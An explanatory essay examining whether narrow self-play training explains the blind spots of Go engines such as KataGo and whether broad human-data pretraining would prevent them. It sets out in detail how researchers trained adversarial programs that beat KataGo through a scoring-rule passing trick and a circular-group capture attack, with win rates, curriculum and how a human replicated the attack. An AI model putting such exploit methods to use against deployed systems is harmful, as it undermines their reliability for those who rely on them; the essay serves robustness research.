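# Does narrow self-play data explain the blind spots of game engines, and would broad pretraining prevent them?

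## The claim and the terms it uses

Go is a two-player board game, and since the late 2010s computer programs have played it better than any human. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Most of its successors learn by self-play, starting with random moves and improving by playing only against themselves. Yet in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, with a plan simple enough for other people to copy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), which reported the weakness, calls such failures blind spots. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system is consistently and badly wrong.

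A common explanation blames the training data. It often comes with a comparison to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from an enormous and varied body of human writing. The explanation and the comparison make two separate claims:

(a) Game engines have blind spots because self-play visits too few kinds of position.

(b) A model pretrained on broad human data would have fewer blind spots.

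Proposition (b) does not follow from (a). Proposition (a) is a claim about why one kind of program fails, while (b) is a prediction about another kind, which learns from different material for a different goal. If engineers added the missing positions to a Go engine's training and every blind spot disappeared, that would establish (a). But (b) could still be false, because a collection of human writing also has rare cases, and they could do just as much damage.

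Tseng, McLean and colleagues give the clearest published version of (a) in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). After finding the same weakness in engines with two different network designs, they call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause. They suggest that an engine whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning has little reason to explore, so it settles on a way of judging groups of stones that fails catastrophically on unusual groups. But they also leave open that the fault lies with "deep learning more generally", which would count against language models too, and they list language models among the systems that fail badly on inputs chosen to cause errors. A reader could therefore accept the best case for (a) and still doubt (b).

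### The rules of Go, as far as they matter

The players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move to another crossing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two adjoining stones have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

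An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can play there only to capture the group, once it has no other liberties. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it cannot escape capture.

An eye is false when the stones around it are not securely connected, so the opponent can capture some of them. In Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who wrote KataGo, gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a cyclic group, which loops round and joins itself.

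Two opposing groups often end up in a capturing race, where they surround each other and neither has two eyes. The group that runs out of liberties first is captured, so a player who miscounts liberties can lose a large part of the board at once. At the end of the game, each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and the second player receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points.

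### How a self-play engine learns

KataGo is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The network described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) takes a board position and returns two main outputs. The policy gives a probability to every possible move, and the value estimates who will win. The input includes a few ready-made facts, such as which stones have exactly one, two or three liberties, but the network has to work out larger counts from the stones.

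The engine does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It runs a tree search, which follows moves and replies several steps ahead. Each pass of the search, called a playout, starts from the current position and walks down through moves already examined until it reaches a new position. There the network supplies a value, and the search averages that value into its estimate for every move along the path. At each fork the walk takes the move with the highest

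V + 1.1 × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

where V is the average value of the positions already examined beyond that move (roughly −1 for a loss and +1 for a win), P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of playouts already spent on it, and T is the number spent on all the moves at that fork. The second part of the sum is a bonus for neglected moves, and it scales with the policy's original probability.

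The bonus depends heavily on that probability. After 100 playouts at a fork, a move with P = 0.3 that has received four of them has a bonus of 0.66, and the search will soon return to it. An untried move with P = 0.001 has a bonus of 0.011, which grows to only 0.11 after 10,000 playouts. Search can repair an error in the policy, but only slowly when the policy gives the right move a probability near zero. Every V in the formula comes from the same network, except where the search reaches the end of a game.

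Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of positions an engine examines before each move. More visits mean stronger play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues rated one KataGo network at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

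The training loop works because the network plus search plays better than the network alone. KataGo plays games against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the policy towards the share of playouts the search gave each move, and the value towards the actual winner. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to learn from. Wu's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. A new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it.

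In this loop, the moves the network favors largely determine its coverage, meaning the share of possible positions that turn up often enough to learn. Wu knew that some positions from human games "would not occur in self-play", and he built in variety. KataGo mixes random noise into the policy at the start of its full searches, varies the board size and komi, and gives Black the chance of free extra moves in 5% of games. In 2.5% of positions, it also branches off to try an alternative move. But 95% of those alternatives are drawn from the policy, some of them from a flattened version of it, so only about one position in 800 gets a fully random alternative.

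Self-play games can also start from different positions. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on KataGo from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes an experiment with a famously hard problem from a 1713 collection. Earlier engines had nearly always failed on it because of its strange shapes. Wu's project started about 70% of self-play games from positions in that problem, with much the same training method as before. After a week, KataGo handled the problem well and proposed several new moves. This counts in favour of (a), though the run was informal and had no controlled comparison.

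### How a language model learns

A language model also uses a neural network that outputs probabilities, but its training targets come from text. Pretraining draws on a huge collection of web pages, books, computer code and forum threads, some of it about Go. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training shifts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over as many as trillions of tokens.

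KataGo's policy learns from the same kind of penalty, but its targets come from the engine's own search, while the language model's targets are whatever people wrote. Human writing varies far more than one program's games, but it also contains human mistakes, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce many of them.

Pretraining yields a system that continues text, and developers then tune it to be useful. They usually train it on example conversations with good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours those that score higher. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. At this stage the model learns from its own output, as KataGo does. A finished chatbot is therefore shaped by tuning as well as broad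 data, which makes (b) awkward to test because a failure might come from either. Many recent models also generate long working before they answer, which resembles extra visits in that it uses more computation on one decision.

### What counts as a blind spot

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and (b) is much more plausible for some of them than for others.

Some gaps turn up in ordinary use. According to a Jane Street post, players knew years before Pelrine's win that the best engines misjudged large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes, and that humans sometimes outdid them there. It tentatively attributes this to the fragility of learned models in general and to "insufficient exploration of certain strategies", so this early diagnosis combines (a) with a rival explanation. Broad human data might well help with such gaps, since ordinary use resembles the human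 record. KataGo's documentation reports a modest effect of this kind. Training on some outside data was unnecessary for top-level play, but it noticeably helped people analyse situations that occur in human games and not in self-play.

Other gaps appear only when someone searches for them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found. Their method was to train an adversary, a program that learns to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. The case for (b) is harder to make for these gaps, because an adversary's training steers towards whatever the victim's data left out. A model with wide coverage can have excellent average results and still do terribly in its worst case, on the inputs that suit it least. The number of gaps found also depends on how hard people searched,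 so "fewer" means little unless both systems have faced a comparable search.

A blind spot is different from general weakness at a task. The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs because it is bad at Go in general. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues require that the adversary beat the victim, the victim beat some third player, and that third player beat the adversary. Without the last result, the adversary might simply be the better player, and its wins would not reveal a particular gap in the victim. Similarly, if a language model plays chess badly throughout the game, its blunders are not evidence of blind spots, and the lack of an identifiable blind spot does not show that its training prevented one.

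### Many examples or many concepts

"Broad data" is also ambiguous. It can mean many different examples, which in Go are positions, or it can mean a wide range of concepts, including explanations, rules, and knowledge from other subjects that happens to carry over. A database of a million varied games has many examples but no explanations, while a beginners' book might have only fifty diagrams but explain what an eye is and why two of them save a group.

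Wu relies on this difference when he compares people with networks. In the Go Magic interview, he says that groups in a loop can fool humans at first, but that people usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it. He says a network is more restricted by its training data, and applies methods that work for ordinary groups to the rare looped ones. More examples help, but capturing races vary in so many ways (shared liberties, large and small eyes, three or four groups at once) that some untrained combination always seems to remain.

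This is the best argument for (b), since a model that has learned the explanation should not need an example of every combination. But KataGo's network receives no verbal explanations, so Wu's comparison cannot show whether a network trained on text learns from it what a pupil learns from a teacher. A language model might describe a cyclic group correctly and still misjudge one on the board.

Proposition (a) is that engines fail on positions that self-play rarely or never produces. Proposition (b) is that training on varied human data, and perhaps human explanations above all, would leave fewer of these blind spots. A third view is that the blind spots come from the network's architecture, which makes some rules easier to learn than others. The fourth and most pessimistic view is that every learned model fails badly on some inputs, and that a determined search will find them however broad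 the model's training was.

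## KataGo and the circular groups it cannot judge

All four views have to explain the same failure. KataGo builds a large group that loops around some enemy stones, wrongly rates the group as safe, and loses the game when its opponent captures it. Wang and colleagues found this by training a program to beat KataGo by any legal means. They did not know that Go programs misjudge looped groups until their program started winning that way.

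### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play many games against KataGo networks whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was that it could run a copy of the victim's network on any position, though it could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run KataGo has at least this much access.

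The adversary used the copy in its search. A self-play engine can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy, because the opponent is itself. The adversary faced a different program, so whenever its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it drew a move from KataGo's policy. At its own turns it searched much as KataGo does. This method models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. The researchers also tried running a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns. This was more accurate, but it multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, and they did not train with it.

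The adversary's network started from random numbers, and a random player loses practically every game to KataGo. It could still learn a little from lost games, because it was also trained to predict things such as which player would end up owning each point. To let it win some games as well, the researchers used a curriculum. For the attack on looped groups, the adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. After ten older networks, it played the strongest one with a reliable rating, first without search, then with 2 visits, then 4, and eventually 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win three quarters of its games before moving on.

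The whole run took about 2,200 days on a V100 graphics processor, against at least 15,900 for KataGo itself. That is 14% of KataGo's training compute, and the share is this high mostly because KataGo had to search deeply before every move in the late stages of the run. The adversary needed only about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even so, this is a lot of computing, which helps explain why years of public use had not exposed a weakness that a person can exploit once they know about it.

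### The passing trick

The first adversary this method produced won in a less interesting way, by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The researchers used Tromp-Taylor rules, a computer scoring system that leaves such stones on the board unless they have no possible way to survive, and gives neither player the empty areas that border both colours. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's area did not count towards its score.

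This adversary, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games. After KataGo's last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, so it lost under rules it had trained on.

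The trick is weak evidence of a deep fault because it is easy to stop. The adversary could not beat KataGo once KataGo used 32 visits or more, which is very little search. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while it still had moves outside its own secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The trick also depends on a scoring method that human players don't use.

These games have some bearing on proposition (a), that self-play visits too few kinds of position. The adversary's own network, much smaller than KataGo's, predicted their results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge such positions if it trains on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because the games looked very different from its self-play.

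The researchers then kept the no-passing rule, which left KataGo about as strong as before, and ran the attack again. This time the adversary learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups.

### One game, move by move

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows a typical game in which KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits and the adversary plays white. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert-level amateur who later beat KataGo himself, provides the commentary.

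The adversary opens badly. By move 9 KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgment the square is dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays close to the edge, so KataGo takes control of the centre.

At move 74 the adversary starts to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which join up into a ring cut off from the rest of KataGo's position. The adversary then has stones both inside and outside the ring.

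KataGo can still save the ring and win by a huge margin until the adversary plays move 189. Pelrine thinks a player with only a few months' experience might find a move that saves it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 it can no longer save the ring. The game runs for another 109 moves, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points.

KataGo's own estimates give almost no warning that it is about to lose a circular group. Wang and colleagues found that in a typical loss, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth instead. In one game, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, it fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250. It was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at 266, at 99% at 268 and below 1% at 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

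### How often the attack works

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the matches below.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo played under the no-passing rule in the first two rows and without it in the other two. The rule did not cause the losses, since the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits without the rule. The figure for ten million visits is less certain because it comes from 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, gives six sample wins at ten million visits, all by large margins of between 89.5 and 167.5 points.

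These rates probably understate how often KataGo falls into the trap. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one KataGo had formed a ring or was one stone short of it. In four of those games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to, partly because its search assumed an opponent who would not defend.

Even a novice can beat the adversary. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies even though its opponents were human, so the test was not quite fair. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the adversary often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.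 Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

More search helps KataGo, up to a point. In ten positions Pelrine picked where KataGo had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the adversary in those games had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. When the researchers continued its training against deeper search, it learned to set longer traps. The average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture was 6.4 moves in games at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in games that the fully trained adversary won at ten million visits.

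The length of the trap matters because the network misjudges the ring in every position until the capture, so the search must look past the capture to get a reliable answer. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Is it really the loop?

The adversary's games look strange in many ways, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the error. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other had a gap in it, but the best next moves and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The test used only a few pairs, but it is good evidence that the ring triggers the error. Wu suspects that the network counts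 the same liberties more than once as information travels round the ring.

Circular groups may be the worst case of a wider problem. Partway through its training, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search, usually by capturing groups that were not circular. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. This version of the attack almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. These results suggest that the network has trouble judging how many liberties large groups have in general, and that search compensates for this in most shapes but not in circular groups.

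### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either engine. ELF OpenGo, for example, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the engine it was playing.

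A person could use the adversary's strategy against other programs far better than the adversary could. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, also on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS. In the other game he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere to win. He also beat the program after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. He later beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

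He places a small group and draws the program into surrounding it, which creates the ring. He then surrounds the ring from outside and tries to make its capture certain before the program's search can detect the threat. Meanwhile, he takes enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. *Vision transformer*, a later page by the same project, adds Golaxy to the list but includes no games against it.

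JBXKata005 is built on KataGo, so its losses do not count as separate evidence. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo each have their own network and training games, yet an attack developed against KataGo also affected them. A Go position can go wrong in so many ways that this should not have happened if each program had only its own random errors. *Vision transformer* concludes that a property common to these programs is a likelier cause than a separate flaw in each. Engines have shared a weakness before, with the ladder, a chase across the board that beginners learn early. Many engines misread ladders, and KataGo avoids the mistake because Wu gave its network a hand-written ladder reader.

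KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned from self-play, and all three combine a deep neural network with the same kind of search. Their networks are all convolutional, which means they build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. The shared flaw is therefore compatible with proposition (a), with a fault in the architecture, and with the view that every learned model fails badly somewhere. Adding more engines of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations. That requires an engine in which someone has changed only the training data or only the network.

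## The view that self-play data are too narrow

According to proposition (a), KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share this error because they all trained on self-play games. On this view, these games almost never contain a large ring in danger, so the networks never have to learn how to judge one.

### Why training leaves the error alone

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and networks easily learn to judge them.

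Training reduces the average error over all positions, and even a huge error adds little to that average if it is rare. Suppose that in one game in a thousand, the network gives a 99% chance of winning to a player who then loses. Each mistake adds 4.6 under the logarithmic penalty described for language models, or 0.0046 per game on average. Raising the probability the network gives the eventual winner from 50% to 51% in a quarter of all games would reduce the average penalty slightly more than eliminating the mistake would. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why training could leave a mistake like this in place for millions of games.

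Wu is more than 70% confident that the blind spot comes from the rarity of rings in the training data combined with the way the network passes liberty counts from point to point. The simple way of counting works in over 99.9% of games, so the network gains little in training from learning a more complicated one that also works for rings.

The lack of a different opponent may add to the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it leaves the engine stuck in a local equilibrium, a way of playing that no small change improves.

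Suppose Black builds a ring that White could capture. White uses the same network, so it also rates the ring as safe. Its policy gives the capturing moves a low probability, its search gives them few playouts, and it plays elsewhere. The ring survives and Black wins. Training then treats that result as the right answer for the positions in the game, so the network learns that the ring was safe, as it was between two copies of this engine. The value estimates how well the engine does against itself, which can be very different from how well it would do against someone who attacks the ring.

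On this view, an engine may learn the wrong thing from the few rings that appear in self-play, and more games of the same kind would not help much.

Self-play does remove weaknesses that are easy to find. If one unexpected move refutes a plan, self-play will probably reach that move eventually, through search or random noise, and the engine will learn from the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore expected any weaknesses left in KataGo to be hard to find. The attack on rings is hard to find because the attacker has to surround the ring over many moves before capturing it, and an occasional random move is very unlikely to produce such a plan.

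### What theory promises

Some mathematical results suggest that self-play should not leave such weaknesses. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games where both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If a Go program reached one and the players alternated colours, no opponent could expect to win more than half the games.

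The proofs apply to idealised versions of self-play. In one of the oldest, called fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best possible reply to the average of the opponent's past play. No engine can do this in Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. KataGo searches for a somewhat better reply to its current version, and only in positions that arise when that version plays itself.

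In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) make the same point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. AlphaZero could in principle solve chess by trial and error, but the game is too large, so it settles on one strong way of playing. That way of playing depends on its memory, computing power and training experience, and may work badly in situations it never met.

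Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, examined where in a game AlphaZero's exploration drops off. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and picks moves partly at random only for the first few turns. After that it plays the move its search favoured most, with some noise in the search. In their Connect Four runs, which used random choices for the first ten moves, the trend in the number of different positions visited at each depth changed abruptly at the tenth move. In Go on a 9-by-9 board, the number stayed fairly level throughout the game, so the problem is worse in some games than in others.

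Direct evidence from an engine other than KataGo also shows that self-play in Go stops well short of making a player unexploitable. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of its games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

### Going round in circles

Self-play can also fail in a way that has little to do with rare positions. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that it relies on the assumption that if each new version beats the one before, it also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

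The assumption that a program improves by learning to beat its current self fails in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but all of them are equally easy to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues say that such cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker or the computer game StarCraft. In Go, players take turns and can see the whole board.

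Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give another reason to expect few cycles among strong Go programs. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height stands for general strength and width for the number of cycles at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, so cycles are common among average players and rare near the best play. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape and check it in nine real games.

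Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a cycle in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This does not strictly contradict Czarnecki and colleagues, who count the cycles at a given level of strength, because the adversary has no obvious level.

A cycle between finished programs does not prove that KataGo cycled during training. Its weaknesses may have changed over time, though. The adversary that beat the strongest KataGo network did badly against a much earlier one, and an adversary that beat the early network did badly against later ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that each version has its own weaknesses. These results do not show whether KataGo ever judged rings correctly and then forgot how. If Wu's estimate is right, forgetting is the less likely explanation, because KataGo had so few rings to learn from.

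### Other gaps in Go engines

If self-play is too narrow, it should miss more than rings. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, list several other known weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses support proposition (a) much better than others.

The clearest case for this view is an opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. It is extremely complicated, and a player who misses certain strange-looking moves ends up behind. Wu dealt with it by adding a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training. Other engines still play some of them badly. This blind spot does seem to have come from a lack of examples.

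Ladders fit this view less well. Each side has only one useful move at a time, but the chase can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome may depend on a stone in the opposite corner. Engines misread ladders most often early in training and with little search, but some errors survive thousands of playouts. Ladders are a basic part of ordinary Go, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation. More likely, the network has trouble following a long chain across the board, which supports the rival view that its design is at fault. KataGo's ladder reader solved the problem without extra data.

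A gap in the data does not always produce a blind spot. In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines don't usually train against this, and it occasionally beats them. But a mirrored game lasts a long time, and at some point the engine will probably play a good move that happens to break the symmetry. Narrow data seem to cause lasting weaknesses only when the engine's general knowledge of Go misleads it, as it does with rings.

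### Training KataGo on one hard problem

Wu tested the idea more directly with the hard problem from 1713, number 120 in the Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Huge groups fight with no margin for error, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. The KataGo network from Wu's 19-day run had failed to analyze it correctly, as had earlier engines.

According to the Jane Street post on the experiment, Wu continued training the strongest network from that run. About 30% of the self-play games were ordinary ones, to keep KataGo good at normal Go. The rest began inside the problem. About a sixth of these started from its opening position, and the others started from positions further along, taken from human attempts at a solution and from lines KataGo preferred in the first few days.

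KataGo received these positions without any comment on who was ahead or what to play. For each starting position, Wu set komi to the value KataGo considered fair at the time, so that a mistake of a point or two could decide the game. He also gave extra weight in training to positions where the policy was furthest from the search result.

During the week, KataGo kept switching between solutions that humans already knew. It rediscovered one of the strangest moves in what human analysts believed was the best line only in the last few days. By the end it was sensitive to differences of a single liberty in the main fights, and it had found a few apparent mistakes in human analyses. The best known human solution had Black winning by three points. KataGo found three new moves and estimated that White would win by two points, or at least by one. Early human study seemed to support the new moves but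 had not confirmed them.

Wu got this large improvement without a different kind of network or learning method, which is strong evidence that a lack of relevant positions had limited KataGo on this problem. But its estimates were still badly off in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move.

People also chose where most of the problem games would start. Wu did this partly because he was not sure that KataGo could learn the problem at all, and he left open whether it would have explored enough from the opening position alone. Teaching KataGo this one problem took 70% of the training games and a team that already knew what KataGo misunderstood. Wu asks whether such weaknesses can be fixed in a more general way.

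### Starting games from other positions

Zahavy and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this experiment in chess. They collected two sets of puzzles that are hard for chess engines. The Challenge set contains puzzles with several steps. The Penrose set has 53 positions, many of them fortresses, in which the side with fewer pieces can draw because the other side cannot break through. People composed or picked these puzzles to be hard for computers, so similar positions had probably never come up in AlphaZero's self-play.

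The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Every version in the table had a million search steps per position.

| Starting positions in self-play | Challenge puzzles solved | Penrose puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chess opening only | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| The test puzzles themselves | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Other puzzles from the same set | not tested | 88.2% |
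| One Penrose position, tested on another | not tested | 11.8% |

AlphaZero improved greatly when it practised on the puzzles themselves. It also did well on puzzles it had not practised if it had trained on a random sample of similar ones. But when it trained on one Penrose position, it failed on a different one. Adding positions to its training fixed its weakness only on positions similar to the added ones.

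They also asked why AlphaZero still failed some Challenge puzzles after practising them. Its score rose to 88% when they added positions from the middle of each solution, and to 94% when they also let it choose moves more randomly in training. A long puzzle is hard to learn even from the right starting point, because one wrong move ruins it and the engine seldom plays the whole solution by chance.

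In both experiments, humans picked the positions. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, instead keeps a store of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many new games from a random one. In 9-by-9 Go, it won about 65% of games against ordinary AlphaZero after equal amounts of training. It also predicted the winner more accurately, even in games played from the empty board. Some of the gain may come from finishing more games rather than from variety. Games that start in the middle end sooner, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many, and each finished game adds one more independent result for training the value estimate.

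Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose starting positions more selectively. They define a position's regret as the average of (V − z)² over the rest of the game, where V is the search's estimate for the move it chose and z is the final result. High regret means the engine's estimates pointed to the wrong outcome for a long stretch. Their engine keeps the positions with the highest regret and returns to them until its evaluations of them improve.

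Across 9-by-9 Go and two other board games, the method finished an average of 77 points ahead of AlphaZero on the Elo rating scale, which means scoring about 61%. The researchers also used it to continue training a 9-by-9 Go engine that had nearly stopped improving. The engine's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while AlphaZero's usual training and Go-Exploit brought no improvement. Go-Exploit finished slightly behind AlphaZero on average in this study, so random variety does not dependably help.

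Neither method seems likely to find the ring, because both take their positions from the engine's own games and searches, and regret depends on how those games end. If neither copy of the engine attacks a ring, the game ends as the engine expected and the regret stays near zero, so an error that both copies share would look like a correct judgment. Neither study tested its engine against a trained adversary, and both used boards much smaller than the 19-by-19 board on which the attack on rings works against the best-known engines.

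### Training against more than one player

A varied set of opponents should break the agreement between the two players, and it might also prevent cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has to do well against rock, paper and scissors at once cannot succeed by switching from one to the next. Czarnecki and colleagues use their spinning top to explain why training needs such a population of strategies.

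Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten chess players that share one network, and gave nine of them a bonus for keeping their pieces on different squares from the others. The team played the same total number of games as an ordinary AlphaZero. The team's best member was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. When the researchers picked the most suitable member for each opening, the team was about 50 points stronger, which amounts to scoring about 57% against AlphaZero.

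With full training, choosing among the team's answers beat its best single member by about nine percentage points on one set of puzzles and by less than two on the other four. More elaborate ways of matching players against each other brought no substantial gain, and Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess is transitive enough not to need them. In their work, training on the missing positions helped far more than a varied team did, though the comparison is not quite fair because the team never trained on the puzzles.

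Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying stronger population methods in Go. One of these, called PSRO, keeps all its earlier players and trains each new one to beat a mixture of them. Tseng and colleagues think such a method might discover the attack on rings by itself and train the weakness away, but they did not test this. Wang and colleagues expect it to need more computation than self-play. But such methods may not be enough, because the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents, and Wu's post suggests that it still had weaknesses of the same kind as the Go engines.

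### What should happen if the view is right

Proposition (a) can be tested. If it is true, KataGo should learn to judge rings correctly once its training includes enough games that start with a large ring in danger, with its network and way of learning unchanged.

Enough examples would have to cover all the variety that Wu described in capturing races, as well as rings of different sizes and rings around both living and dead groups. The chess results suggest that an engine will learn the kinds of ring it practises and others much like them. If so, it will withstand the old adversary but remain vulnerable to a new one that uses an unfamiliar kind of ring. To close the blind spot, KataGo would also have to withstand adversaries trained against the improved version. Its training has included positions with rings since December 2022, so this can now be tested.

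## The view that broad human data leave fewer blind spots

Proposition (b), that a model pretrained on broad human data would have fewer blind spots, has no standard published defence. People seem to infer it from the looser idea that AI systems become harder to break as they become more capable and general. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers took part in the attack on KataGo, calls this a common assumption among people who work on AI safety.

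FAR.AI also comes closest to stating (b). It raises the possibility that "more general systems might be robust" even though narrow superhuman ones are not, but has doubts because attackers could still exploit large language models, the most general systems of the time, after a good deal of adversarial training.

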